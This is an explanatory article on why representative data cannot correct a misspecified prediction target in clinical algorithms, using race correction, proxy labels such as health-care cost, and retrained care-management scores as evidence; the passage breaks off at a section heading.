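# Why representative data cannot fix a misspecified target, with evidence from revised clinical algorithms

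## What a clinical algorithm predicts, and how its label can differ from its purpose

A prediction algorithm learns to predict the quantity recorded in its training data, even if the decision it informs depends on a different quantity. When the two differ systematically, a larger or better balanced sample makes the algorithm's estimates of the recorded quantity more precise but does not correct the difference.

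Clinical algorithms are rules and equations that turn facts about a patient into a number or a category. Doctors, hospitals and insurers use them to diagnose illness, advise patients and decide who gets scarce treatment. They range from point scores that a doctor can add up by hand to equations in laboratory software and machine-learning models that run on insurance claims. In the United States, many of them give, or until recently gave, different results for patients of different recorded race. Medical bodies have revised several of these since 2020, so researchers can test the claim above fairly directly by running the same patients' data through the old and new versions.

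### How developers make a clinical equation

Developing a clinical algorithm should begin with a decision that somebody has to make. In their thirteen-step guide, *Developing clinical prediction models*, Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) ask developers to settle at the outset whom the model is for, who will use it, which health outcome it should predict and which decisions it will inform. The intended outcome is the quantity the decision-maker cares about. If a clinic wants to know which patients to send for a diabetes blood test, the intended outcome is whether a patient has diabetes.

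Developers must choose a recorded variable for a clinical algorithm to predict, called its label or target. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, by Coots, Linn and colleagues, shows why this choice matters with a small diabetes model. The model's label combined participants' blood test results from a US government health survey with their answers about whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes. If the label had used only the answers, the model would have come closer to predicting diagnoses than disease, and it could have underestimated the risk in groups with less access to doctors. Diagnosis would then have been a proxy label, which stands in for an intended outcome that is hard to record.

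The developers next choose the inputs, here age and body-mass index (weight relative to height). Many clinical inputs are markers, which are measurable substances or signs that doctors use to estimate something harder to measure. The developers then draw a sample, here about 18,000 survey participants aged 18 to 70, and fit the equation. If *x* stands for a patient's inputs and *y* for the label, fitting means searching for the function *f* that minimizes the average of a penalty *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*), which grows as the prediction and label move apart. The intended outcome does not appear in that expression, so any connection between the finished equation and diabetes depends on *y*, which the developers chose before fitting. The usual test of a finished model has the same limit, because it also compares *f*(*x*) with *y*, using patients whom the developers held back from the fitting.

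### Faults in the sample, the inputs and the target

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two hypothetical engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's, and it improves after she adds many more images of women. Her colleague trains a model on human assessors' ratings of job candidates, and it seldom predicts that a woman will be suitable. He also adds many more women to his data, but the model's behaviour does not change, because the ratings were a biased proxy for the candidates' actual qualifications and the new ratings had the same bias. This distinction also applies in medicine, where three faults need to be kept apart.

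A sampling fault means that the wrong people are in the data. Representative data match the make-up of the population in which the algorithm will be used, and many well-known datasets fall short of this. About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a standard dataset for training image classifiers, came from the United States and 1% from China. Suresh and Guttag cite work in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on "bridegroom" images from Pakistan or India than on those from North America and Western Europe. They also note that if a group makes up 5% of the population, a perfectly representative sample may still contain too few of its members for a reliable fit, so developers sometimes need to collect data on more of them than their share of the population would give.

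The American Heart Association's score for the risk of death among patients hospitalized with heart failure may be a medical example of unrepresentative data. The score rates Black patients as lower risk. Coots and colleagues suggest that the Black patients in its training data may have had unusually good access to heart specialists, and they advise against using the score in hospitals that serve poorer populations if the patients there differ much from that sample. Their explanation is a conjecture about which patients were included in the data, and a broader sample could settle it.

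An input fault occurs when a marker relates differently to what it indicates in one group than in another. Laboratories use blood levels of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, list several influences on creatinine that are unrelated to filtration, including diet, muscle mass and certain drugs. The antibiotic trimethoprim, for example, raises blood creatinine without changing filtration. If such influences differ on average between two groups, the same creatinine reading corresponds to different kidney function in each. A representative sample will reveal this discrepancy, which is useful, but correcting it requires a better marker or an additional one.

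In a target fault, the label or the definition behind it differs systematically from the intended outcome, so the target is misspecified. Suresh and Guttag's examples are using arrests to measure crime and painkiller prescriptions to measure pain. The best-known medical example is using a patient's future cost to measure need for care. When the error is systematic, for instance larger for one group than for another, it is usually called label bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) distinguishes label bias from a shortage of data about a group. It gives underdiagnosis as a medical source of label bias, because people who get poor care, or none, have illnesses that are missing from their records.

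A target can be faulty even when the data are recorded correctly. Lung specialists, for example, compare a patient with a reference equation, which gives the value expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Even if the measurements behind the equation are excellent, people may still dispute whom to count as the standard of health. Careful recording also cannot remove what the philosopher Eran Tal calls target specification bias. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, this bias arises because labels come from the actual world, while decision-makers often care about a counterfactual, such as how a patient would fare under a treatment nobody gave. No dataset contains that outcome, so developers have to infer it from background knowledge of the field.

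Suresh and Guttag classify both faulty inputs and faulty labels as measurement bias, but we have to separate the two to determine what more data can do. If only an input is faulty, comparing predictions with labels in each group will expose the error, because the label is still a sound standard. When the label itself is faulty, the same comparison uses the wrong standard and can produce results that look excellent.

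Real cases can mix the faults, as Suresh and Guttag warn. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a manual for health organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) use the pulse oximeter as their example of an algorithm that has the right target but performs poorly for an under-represented group. The device estimates blood oxygen from light that passes through the skin. It performed poorly in Black patients, and they write that this was likely because its developers had trained it mostly on White patients. But the light is also a marker of blood oxygen, and skin colour may affect it. How much a more diverse sample would improve the device depends on whether its other readings contain enough information to correct for the effect of skin colour.

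### Race correction and the challenge to it

A race correction is a term in an equation, or a separate equation, that changes a clinical result according to the patient's recorded race. The heart-failure score just mentioned adds three points of risk for any patient not recorded as Black. In lung testing, the correction is built into the software of the spirometer, which measures how much air a person can breathe out and how fast. According to *Science reflects history as society influences science* (2018), American spirometers applied correction factors of 10–15% for patients labelled Black and 4–6% for those labelled Asian.

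Race correction also began with the spirometer. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the mid-nineteenth century, when John Hutchinson invented the instrument in London and Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician in the United States, used a version of it to compare enslaved Black people with free White people. Cartwright's figures put the Black group's lung function about 20% lower, which he took as proof of a natural fitness for slavery, without considering malnutrition or bad housing. Black scholars, including the mathematician Kelly Miller, attacked such arguments with little effect. In 1974 a study of Black and White asbestos workers reported a 13% difference, again without accounting for social and environmental causes, and manufacturers built a modified form of that figure into their machines. A systematic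 review led by Lundy Braun of Brown University later found that the studies behind these corrections had rarely defined race (Brown University, 2013).

Most later corrections arose differently, when developers ran a regression on a dataset of patients and outcomes, found that race was associated with the outcome, and kept it in. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) call this "a defensible empirical logic" but argue that it is the source of the problem. Their article, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in June, lists thirteen tools that used race, in fields ranging from kidney and heart medicine to obstetrics and cancer care. Some developers had given no reason why the groups should differ. Others had given reasons that Vyas and colleagues traced to outdated racial science or biased data. They wrote that anyone who proposes a correction should be able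 to show robust evidence for it, a plausible causal mechanism, and grounds for thinking that it will relieve inequities rather than deepen them.

The article came out during the Covid-19 pandemic, weeks after the murder of George Floyd, and Horsfall and colleagues credit both events with turning a complaint among specialists into institutional reform. By 2021, the kidney and birth equations no longer included race terms, and in 2023 the European and American lung societies endorsed a race-neutral reference equation.

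There is a serious case for keeping race in some equations. Coots and colleagues point out that developers added the race term to the kidney equation to make its estimates accurate for both Black and non-Black patients, and that deleting it made Black patients look sicker than they probably were. Vyas and colleagues would answer that accuracy on past data doesn't show whether a difference is biological or a result of how society has treated people. Both points can be true of the same equation. A race term captures a difference between groups that the other inputs did not explain, and any of the three faults can produce such a difference. In the STONE score, which estimates the chance of a kidney stone, the race term failed when other researchers tested the score on new patients, so a fresh sample was enough to reveal a problem. When a marker behaves differently in two groups, a race term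 can make the estimates right on average but will still be wrong for individuals who are not typical of their group. When the label itself is racially biased, the race term builds that bias into the tool.

### Why representative data became the usual remedy

Suresh and Guttag observe that people commonly blame the harms of machine learning on "biased data", a phrase broad enough to cover every fault described above. Blaming the data suggests that better data would solve the problem. Medical statisticians already had their own reasons for wanting representative data. *Prediction of Walking and Arm Recovery after Stroke*, a review of prediction research, lists recruiting representative cohorts among the practices that all the guidelines it consulted recommend, and with good reason. Efthimiou and colleagues cite a study in which only about a fifth of people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders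 would have qualified for a typical clinical trial, and those who would not have qualified were hospitalized with psychosis more often. A model fitted to trial patients could therefore underestimate the risk in everyone else.

More representative data has also improved some clinical algorithms. Horsfall and colleagues describe a 2018 revision of the pooled cohort equations, an American calculator of heart-disease risk that had overestimated the risk for most patients. The revised version used a more diverse dataset and predicted risk much better, especially for Black Americans.

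Kidney medicine shows the limits of representative data. A 1976 equation was based on 249 hospitalized Canadian men. Its 1999 successor was based on 1,628 patients, including women and Black people, and Mohottige and colleagues report that the field regarded this as an advance in equity. The new equation was more accurate, and it also introduced the multiplier for Black patients. Because the sample included Black patients, the developers could see that creatinine was higher in this group at the same level of kidney function, but they could not tell why from the sample.

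Representation is also easier to check than the choice of target. Anyone with access to a dataset can count how many members of each group it contains, and lawmakers can require this count, as the European Union has in its AI Act. No comparable check exists for a wrong target. Obermeyer and colleagues say that a person has to state what the algorithm should predict and then hold it to that. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, call bias from mismeasured proxies harder to detect than other kinds. The *Playbook* team, after working with dozens of organisations, also judged wrong targets to be far more common than sampling faults. This judgment is based on the team's experience rather than a survey, and a team looking for wrong targets is likely to find more of them.

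The table classifies four clinical cases by the main fault in each. The calculator for birth after a caesarean is the hardest to classify. Its label is a plain recorded event, and Coots and colleagues do not count label bias among its problems. They think its race term captured a mixture of unmeasured factors such as income, education and access to care, which puts the fault in the inputs. A critic could reply that the target is also at fault, because past births reflect the care women received, whereas a woman deciding today wants to know her chances with good care.

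| Case | Intended outcome | What developers fitted the equation to | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care management | Need for extra care | Future health-care costs | Target: a proxy label |
| Kidney function | The kidneys' filtration rate | Direct measurements of filtration | Input: creatinine is a flawed marker |
| Lung function | Whether a patient's lungs are impaired | Lung function of healthy non-smokers | Target: a disputed definition of normal |
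| Birth after caesarean | A woman's chance of vaginal birth if she attempts labour | Results of earlier attempts | Input: race stands in for unmeasured causes; arguably the target as well |

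## The mathematics of more data and a wrong label

More data cannot correct a wrong label because the model is fitted to predict that label. Let *Y* be the intended outcome, *Y*′ the label that developers use in its place, and *X* a patient's inputs. If the developers penalize squared errors, the best prediction for patients with inputs *x* is their average label, written E[*Y*′ | *X* = *x*], where E means an average over the population and the bar means "given". A model fitted to a sample only approximates that average, because chance affects who is in the sample.

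The approximation improves as the sample grows. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that some methods converge on E[*Y*′ | *X*] for any distribution of the data, as long as the label has a finite average. *Stone's theorem for distributional regression in Wasserstein distance* (2023) explains that one such method is nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the labels of the most similar patients in the sample. It converges if the number of neighbours grows without limit while their share of the sample shrinks toward zero.

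Now write *f*ₙ for a model fitted to *n* patients. Its distance from the average intended outcome has two parts:

*f*ₙ(*x*) − E[*Y* | *X* = *x*] = (*f*ₙ(*x*) − E[*Y*′ | *X* = *x*]) + E[*Y*′ − *Y* | *X* = *x*]

The part in round brackets comes from having a finite sample, and it shrinks as *n* grows. The last term is the average label error among patients with inputs *x*. It does not contain *n*, so it stays the same size however many patients the developers add.

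Less flexible models have the same problem, as Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) show for linear regression in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*. Regression on the proxy label recovers the right coefficients on average if the label error is uncorrelated with both the inputs and the intended outcome. If the error is correlated with the inputs, the estimates are inconsistent, meaning they do not converge to the true coefficients as the sample grows.

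### An invented example with health costs

Suppose that treating an illness costs $1,000 in group A but $750 in group B, because B patients receive less care for the same illness. A programme is meant to enrol the sickest patients. Its developers train a model to predict next year's spending, and the programme enrols anyone with a prediction of at least $4,000. For simplicity, assume that each patient has the same number of illnesses next year as last year.

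If past spending is the only input, the model predicts that each patient will spend what they spent last year, which is correct in both groups. A patients qualify with four illnesses, but B patients need six, because a B patient with five spends $3,750, which is too little to qualify. The developers would get the same model if the sample were 10% or 90% group B, or a hundred times larger, because the same line fits both groups. They would also find nothing wrong if they checked calibration within each group, since the predictions match recorded spending exactly.

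Now suppose the number of illnesses is the only input and the model estimates a single cost per illness. That cost is a weighted average of $1,000 and $750, so it is positive for any mix of patients in the sample. Patients with more illnesses therefore always get higher predictions, and the model ranks patients correctly by need. But the mix affects how many illnesses a patient needs to qualify. If the sample has equal numbers of equally ill patients from each group, the model estimates $875 per illness and everybody needs five. If the sample has only A patients, everybody needs four. A programme that enrolled a fixed number of people from the top of the ranking would choose the same people with either sample.

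| Inputs | Prediction per illness | Illnesses an A patient needs | Illnesses a B patient needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past spending | $1,000 in A, $750 in B | 4 | 6 |
| Number of illnesses and group | $1,000 in A, $750 in B | 4 | 6 |
| Number of illnesses, balanced sample | $875 in both | 5 | 5 |

In real data, spending also varies between equally sick people. Suppose that group B patients with four illnesses spend $3,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $4,000, and that their need, measured as what the same care would cost in group A, is $4,000. An analyst who samples 16 of them and computes the usual 95% confidence interval will get one that includes $4,000 about 83% of the time, assuming sample averages are normally distributed. With 100 patients this falls to 29%, and with 10,000 it practically never happens, because more data narrow the interval around $3,000, which is the wrong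 figure for need.

The expected squared error of the analyst's average is 1,000² + 4,000²/*n*, and only the second term falls as *n* grows. Correct labels with the same spread would have an expected squared error of 4,000²/*n*, so 17 of them would give a lower error than any number of wrong labels. If the label error were only $100, the analyst would need more than 1,600 correct labels to do better than an unlimited supply of proxy labels, and a cheap proxy might well be the better choice.

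### Changing the mix of groups

Developers who worry about representation often collect more data on one group or give its members more weight. Suppose that the recorded outcome is higher by *d* in one group than in the other for patients with the same inputs, and that the model leaves group out. Let *p* be that group's share of the sample. Assume also that the inputs are independent of group, so the share is *p* at every value of *x*. If *m*(*x*) is the average outcome in the other group, the model's prediction approaches

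*p*(*m*(*x*) + *d*) + (1 − *p*)*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*) + *pd*

The average error (recorded outcome minus this prediction) is (1 − *p*)*d* in the group with the offset and −*pd* in the other. These errors differ by *d* whatever the value of *p*. If *d* is 8 units and the group makes up 10% of the sample, the errors are 7.2 and −0.8. At 50% they are 4 and −4. Rebalancing shifts some of the error from the smaller group to the larger one, which may be fairer, but the gap between them remains *d*.

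The effect on patients depends on the source of *d*. If the label is correct and a marker behaves differently in the two groups, as creatinine does, these are real errors about patients' health, and *d* is the equation's differential bias, the difference between the groups in its average error. Researchers can test the prediction by reweighting kidney data. If *d* is an error in the label, and the two groups are truly alike at the same inputs, then every prediction is too high by *pd*. The developers could remove that error by leaving the mislabelled group out of the sample, but this would make the sample less representative, and they would already have to know whose labels are right.

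The independence assumption seldom holds, because inputs usually carry some information about group membership. In general, the prediction is off by *d* times *π*(*x*), the mislabelled group's share of people in the sample with inputs *x*. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, prove a version of this for label errors that depend only on group. They compare a model's predictions for two versions of the same application, one edited to look male and one to look female. The difference between the predictions equals the difference a model trained on correct labels would show, plus the label's group offset times the resulting change in *π*.

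They tried this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as the truth and made biased labels by adding a random amount with average *b* to the men's scores and subtracting a random amount with the same average from the women's. The models did not have gender as an input, but they used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. The embeddings revealed gender so well that editing an application changed *π* by 0.91, so nearly the whole offset of 2*b* passed into the predictions. When *b* was 2.5, the top fifth of applicants contained almost no women. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* also found that label bias did more damage in datasets whose other inputs revealed group membership.

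Rebalancing does very little in that situation. By Bayes' rule, cutting a group's weight to a quarter divides the odds of belonging to it by four. If the inputs indicate a 50% probability of membership, *π* drops from 0.5 to 0.2. If they indicate a 99% probability, *π* drops only from 0.99 to 0.96, and almost all of the label error remains.

### When an additional input makes predictions worse

In the cost example, adding group to the number of illnesses improved the predictions of spending and spoiled the ranking by need. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give the general condition for this. Let *X* be the inputs already in a model and *Z* a candidate for inclusion. The simple model predicts *S* = E[*Y*′ | *X*] and the complex one predicts *C* = E[*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*]. Then

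E[(*C* − *Y*)²] − E[(*S* − *Y*)²] = E[Var(*Y*′ | *X*)] − E[Var(*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*)] − 2E[Cov(*C*, *Y* | *X*)]

The left side is positive when the complex model is worse at predicting the intended outcome. Var is variance, a measure of spread. The first two terms on the right measure how much *Z* improves predictions of the label, an amount that is never negative. Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Here it measures how much the complex model's predictions move with the intended outcome among people with the same *X*.

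An extra input therefore helps predict the target only if that covariance is more than half of the improvement in predicting the label. When the label is correct, the covariance equals the whole improvement, so the usual advice that more information cannot hurt is correct. If the covariance is zero or negative, any input that changes the predictions makes them less accurate for the target.

The cost example illustrates the theorem for patients with four illnesses, half of them from each group. The complex model predicts their spending exactly and the simple one is off by $500, so the improvement on the label is 500², or 250,000. The covariance is zero because these patients all have the same need. Measured against that need of $4,000, the simple model is $500 too low for everybody, a squared error of 250,000. The complex model is right for group A and $1,000 too low for group B, an average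 squared error of 500,000. Its error on need is therefore 250,000 higher than the simple model's, as the theorem requires.

For a single input *Z* that enters the model linearly, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simpler test. Developers should leave *Z* out if, among people with the same *X*, its correlations with the label and the intended outcome have opposite signs. Their example is a model that predicts future arrests, which depend on both behaviour and policing, to help judges assess the risk of future crime. Its inputs are a person's past arrests and, in the complex version, how heavily the police patrol the person's neighbourhood.

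Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. Offences there are more likely to lead to arrest, so that person has probably offended less. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, they will probably also offend less in future, but they are still more likely to be arrested. Adding neighbourhood to a model that predicts arrests therefore raises their predicted risk when it should lower it.

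In a 2023 preprint, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues modelled neighbourhood, policing, behaviour and arrests with linear equations, scaling every variable to a variance of one. They set three links at 0.4: from policing to arrests, from behaviour to arrests, and between a person's past and future behaviour. They then varied *β*, the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour. When *β* is zero, their algebra gives neighbourhood a covariance of about 0.31 with future arrests and −0.064 with future behaviour, among people with equal records. Because the signs are opposite, the model should omit neighbourhood. The covariance with behaviour turns positive once *β* passes about 0.09, but the model without neighbourhood remains better until *β* is near 0.38, because a weak correlation in the right direction does not offset the larger error in the label.

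They also used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. Since nobody knows who reoffended, they simulated that outcome under different assumptions. The simple model was better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and the complex model was better if they were sufficiently more likely to. So the experiment does not show whether real risk scores should include neighbourhood. Developers can compute neighbourhood's correlation with arrests from their data, but they cannot compute its correlation with crime, even with more arrest records, because those records do not show who committed crimes.

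The admissions study provides a check because the better labels, the original scores, are available. Isley and colleagues compared models that used embeddings with models that used only 396 features drawn up with admissions staff, such as coursework and work experience. The embeddings improved predictions of the biased scores but worsened predictions of the original scores. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same pattern in data on health costs and illness.

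Mikhaeil and colleagues reanalysed the arrest simulation with a measurement model, which treats crime as an unobserved quantity and describes how crime and policing together produce arrests. The model predicted crime better than either keeping neighbourhood as an input or dropping it. But the arrest data cannot determine all of the model's parameters, so some must come from outside knowledge. When that knowledge is poor, the method mainly shows how much the predictions depend on the assumptions.

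### Accurate records of the wrong outcome

In the examples so far, the label measures something other than the intended outcome, such as spending instead of need or arrests instead of crime. A label can also record the right kind of outcome, with every entry correct, and still be wrong for the decision. The standard example is an American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home.

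*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict deaths from pneumonia, in which neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.) But another method in the project, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in a talk that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that followed the prediction would have sent pneumonia patients with asthma home.

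The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and chose logistic regression for use with patients. The regression had learned the pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 of the patients to fit a more accurate model whose terms people can inspect, and asthma again appeared protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana's team suspected the same cause. They could delete or redraw such terms, but only because they knew something about hospital care that the death records did not contain.

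Caruana and colleagues present this as an argument for models that people can read. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that the problem was the target, making this a case of the target specification bias described earlier. The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if all patients received the same care. The hospitals had counted the deaths correctly, but the labels recorded deaths under the unequal care that patients had actually received. Tal distinguishes this from label bias, where a label misstates what happened, for example because a test missed a disease.

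Tal finds the same problem in diagnosis. A biopsy may detect skin cancer very reliably, but doctors in the United States typically diagnose Black patients at a later stage. A model that reproduces the biopsy record predicts who will receive a diagnosis under current practice, whereas a doctor deciding whether to refer a patient wants to know what a timely test would find.

Tal argues that data from more patients at the same hospital would not have exposed the asthma error, because the hospital would have gone on treating asthma patients differently. He compares the error with systematic error in measurement, which repeating the measurement does not change. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free from all outside influences, which no laboratory has. Physicists therefore judge an atomic clock's accuracy by estimating how far its conditions depart from the ideal,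 not by whether it agrees with itself or with another clock. For instance, they vary the density of the atoms and calculate what the frequency would be at zero density.

Tal goes further in his summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, writing that this bias tends to grow as data quality improves, because the effects behind it are real. He offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. In a small sample, chance could hide the apparent benefit of asthma. If clerks often failed to record asthma, patients with and without it would look more alike than they were, and the estimated benefit would be too small. Correcting the records would make asthma look more protective, and the model would more confidently rank patients with asthma as safe to send home.

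The claim is less convincing for a different kind of data. Records of who went to intensive care, and why, could help researchers estimate what would have happened under equal treatment, and Tal himself recommends causal inference methods for this. His argument also depends on what decision the prediction is used for. If a hospital wants to forecast next year's deaths under its current practices, recorded mortality is the right target, and the asthma pattern improves the forecast.

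*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that the error need not show up once doctors start using a model. In its hypothetical example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and decides to reserve it for those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. They then die sooner, which widens the survival gap between them and patients with slower-growing tumours. This raises the model's AUC, so new data would seem to confirm the model because of the harm it had caused.

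Their proof covers a simple setting with one treatment, two types of patient and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They show that when AUC rises after deployment, patients may have been helped or harmed, depending on the hospital's earlier policy and on whether doctors treat the patients predicted to do well or those predicted to do badly. They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed outcomes and so was of no use for the treatment decision.

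### When a larger or better sample helps

More data helps when the error in the label is random noise. Suppose that *Y*′ = *Y* + *N*, where the noise *N* is independent of the inputs. Then E[*Y*′ | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*] + E[*N*], so every prediction shifts by the same constant and the ranking stays correct. If the noise averages zero, there is no shift. Adding patients reduces the chance error in the fitted model, although halving that error takes about four times as many patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding inputs cannot hurt in this case, if the sample is large enough that chance error is negligible.

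Labels that record only yes or no need more care, because a missed diagnosis can only turn a yes into a no. If doctors miss the same share of diabetes cases whatever a patient's inputs, the model's predictions will be too low but will still rank patients correctly. If the share differs, the ranking can reverse. For example, an insured patient might have a true risk of 8% and an uninsured patient 10%. If doctors miss a tenth of cases among insured people and two-fifths among the uninsured, the predictions will approach 7.2% and 6%, and more diagnoses collected in the same way will not correct them. Mikhaeil and colleagues, who model a similar problem, had to take the difference in diagnosis rates from public health research.

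A better sample also helps when the label is correct but some groups are missing. A fitted model converges on the right average only for the kinds of people in the sample, and it extrapolates for everyone else. Adding the missing people solves this if the inputs capture what makes their outcomes different, as the images did for the smile detector. If the inputs do not capture it, the calculation with *p* and *d* applies, and the new data only move the error from one group to the other.

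Sometimes the label is correct but exists only for selected people, as when a hospital has test results only for the patients its doctors chose to test. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) separates this problem from label bias and describes a common correction, which weights each recorded case by the inverse of its chance of selection. A tested patient who had a one-in-ten chance of being tested counts ten times, to represent nine similar patients without results as well. When the chances are small, a few patients get very large weights and the estimates vary a lot from sample to sample, so a larger sample is valuable. Weighting cannot make up for a kind of patient that doctors never test. If the test reads too low in one group, the weighted estimate for that group will also be too low.

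## Care-management scores retrained on the same patients with different labels

The invented example of health costs has a real counterpart in American care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses a team of nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are scarce, so hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to decide whom to consider. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the largest in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The fault was in its target, because its label was future cost, a proxy for need. Outsiders can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but this team had its inputs, predictions and label, along with the patients' medical records, so they could test what happens when only the label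 changes.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

The data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, to predict total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

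The score was well calibrated on cost in both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the costs were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which do not depend on whether a doctor has made a diagnosis. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the team calculated that these gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

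Spending explains how both results can be true. Black patients cost more on average, at $8,442 a year against $7,540 for White patients, so a simple comparison would not have suggested that they received less care. But they were also sicker, averaging 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The gap fell to $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions, so about a third of it came from differences in which illnesses people had. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which would fit a pattern of late treatment.

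Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap in this sample. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers that come with poverty, such as transport, inflexible jobs and childcare, as well as discrimination and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors and found that those with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The hospital data cannot show how much each cause contributed, but any algorithm that accurately predicts spending will reproduce the gap whatever its causes.

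The team also used a simulation to estimate how many Black patients the score was leaving out. They repeatedly replaced a White patient just above the programme's threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team's retrained models give a more realistic figure for the share that a better algorithm would select. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance, and it only swapped White patients out and Black patients in.

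### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three used the same patients, the same inputs (again without race) and the same method. They differed only in the label:

- total cost in the following year
- avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays
- the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year

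The team trained each model on a random two-thirds of the data and tested it on the remaining third. The table gives the share of all patients' costs and illnesses accounted for by those whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, and the percentage of that group who were Black.

| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
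|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the label it was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that the models otherwise look similar, because no column of costs or illnesses varies by more than 4.4 percentage points, but the differences are larger in relative terms. The model trained on chronic conditions captured 41% more of the illness and 27% less of the spending than the model trained on total cost. A programme meant mainly to save money might count that as a loss. The Black share nearly doubled, and with standard errors of about 0.3 percentage points, chance is not a plausible explanation.

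Since the patients were the same each time, the sample cannot explain the difference either. The company had trained its algorithm on national data, whereas the new total-cost model was trained on the hospital's own patients, about as representative a sample as possible. That model's top group was 14.1% Black, compared with 17.7% for the company's score. The comparison is rough, because the 17.7% figure covers all the patients and the two models may differ in other ways, but there is no sign that a closer match between sample and population helped.

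Balancing the groups does not seem to help either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) introduces a measure called AEquity, which compares how readily a model learns the labels of different groups. It applies the measure to each of the three labels in a subset of 1,024 patients from the public version of the hospital data, half of them Black and half White. The difference between the groups persisted with the cost labels and disappeared with chronic conditions.

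Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions and saw information from patients' records, so they could in principle have corrected the score, but they corrected very little. The patients who enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, were 19.2% Black. Simulated random enrolment among people with similar scores gave 18.3%, and chance could easily account for the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the figure to 26.9%, and those enrolled would have accounted for almost twice as much of the population's chronic illness. The simulations leave out administrative reasons for enrolling or refusing someone, so they may overstate how much freedom the doctors had.

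### The maker's replication on 3.7 million patients

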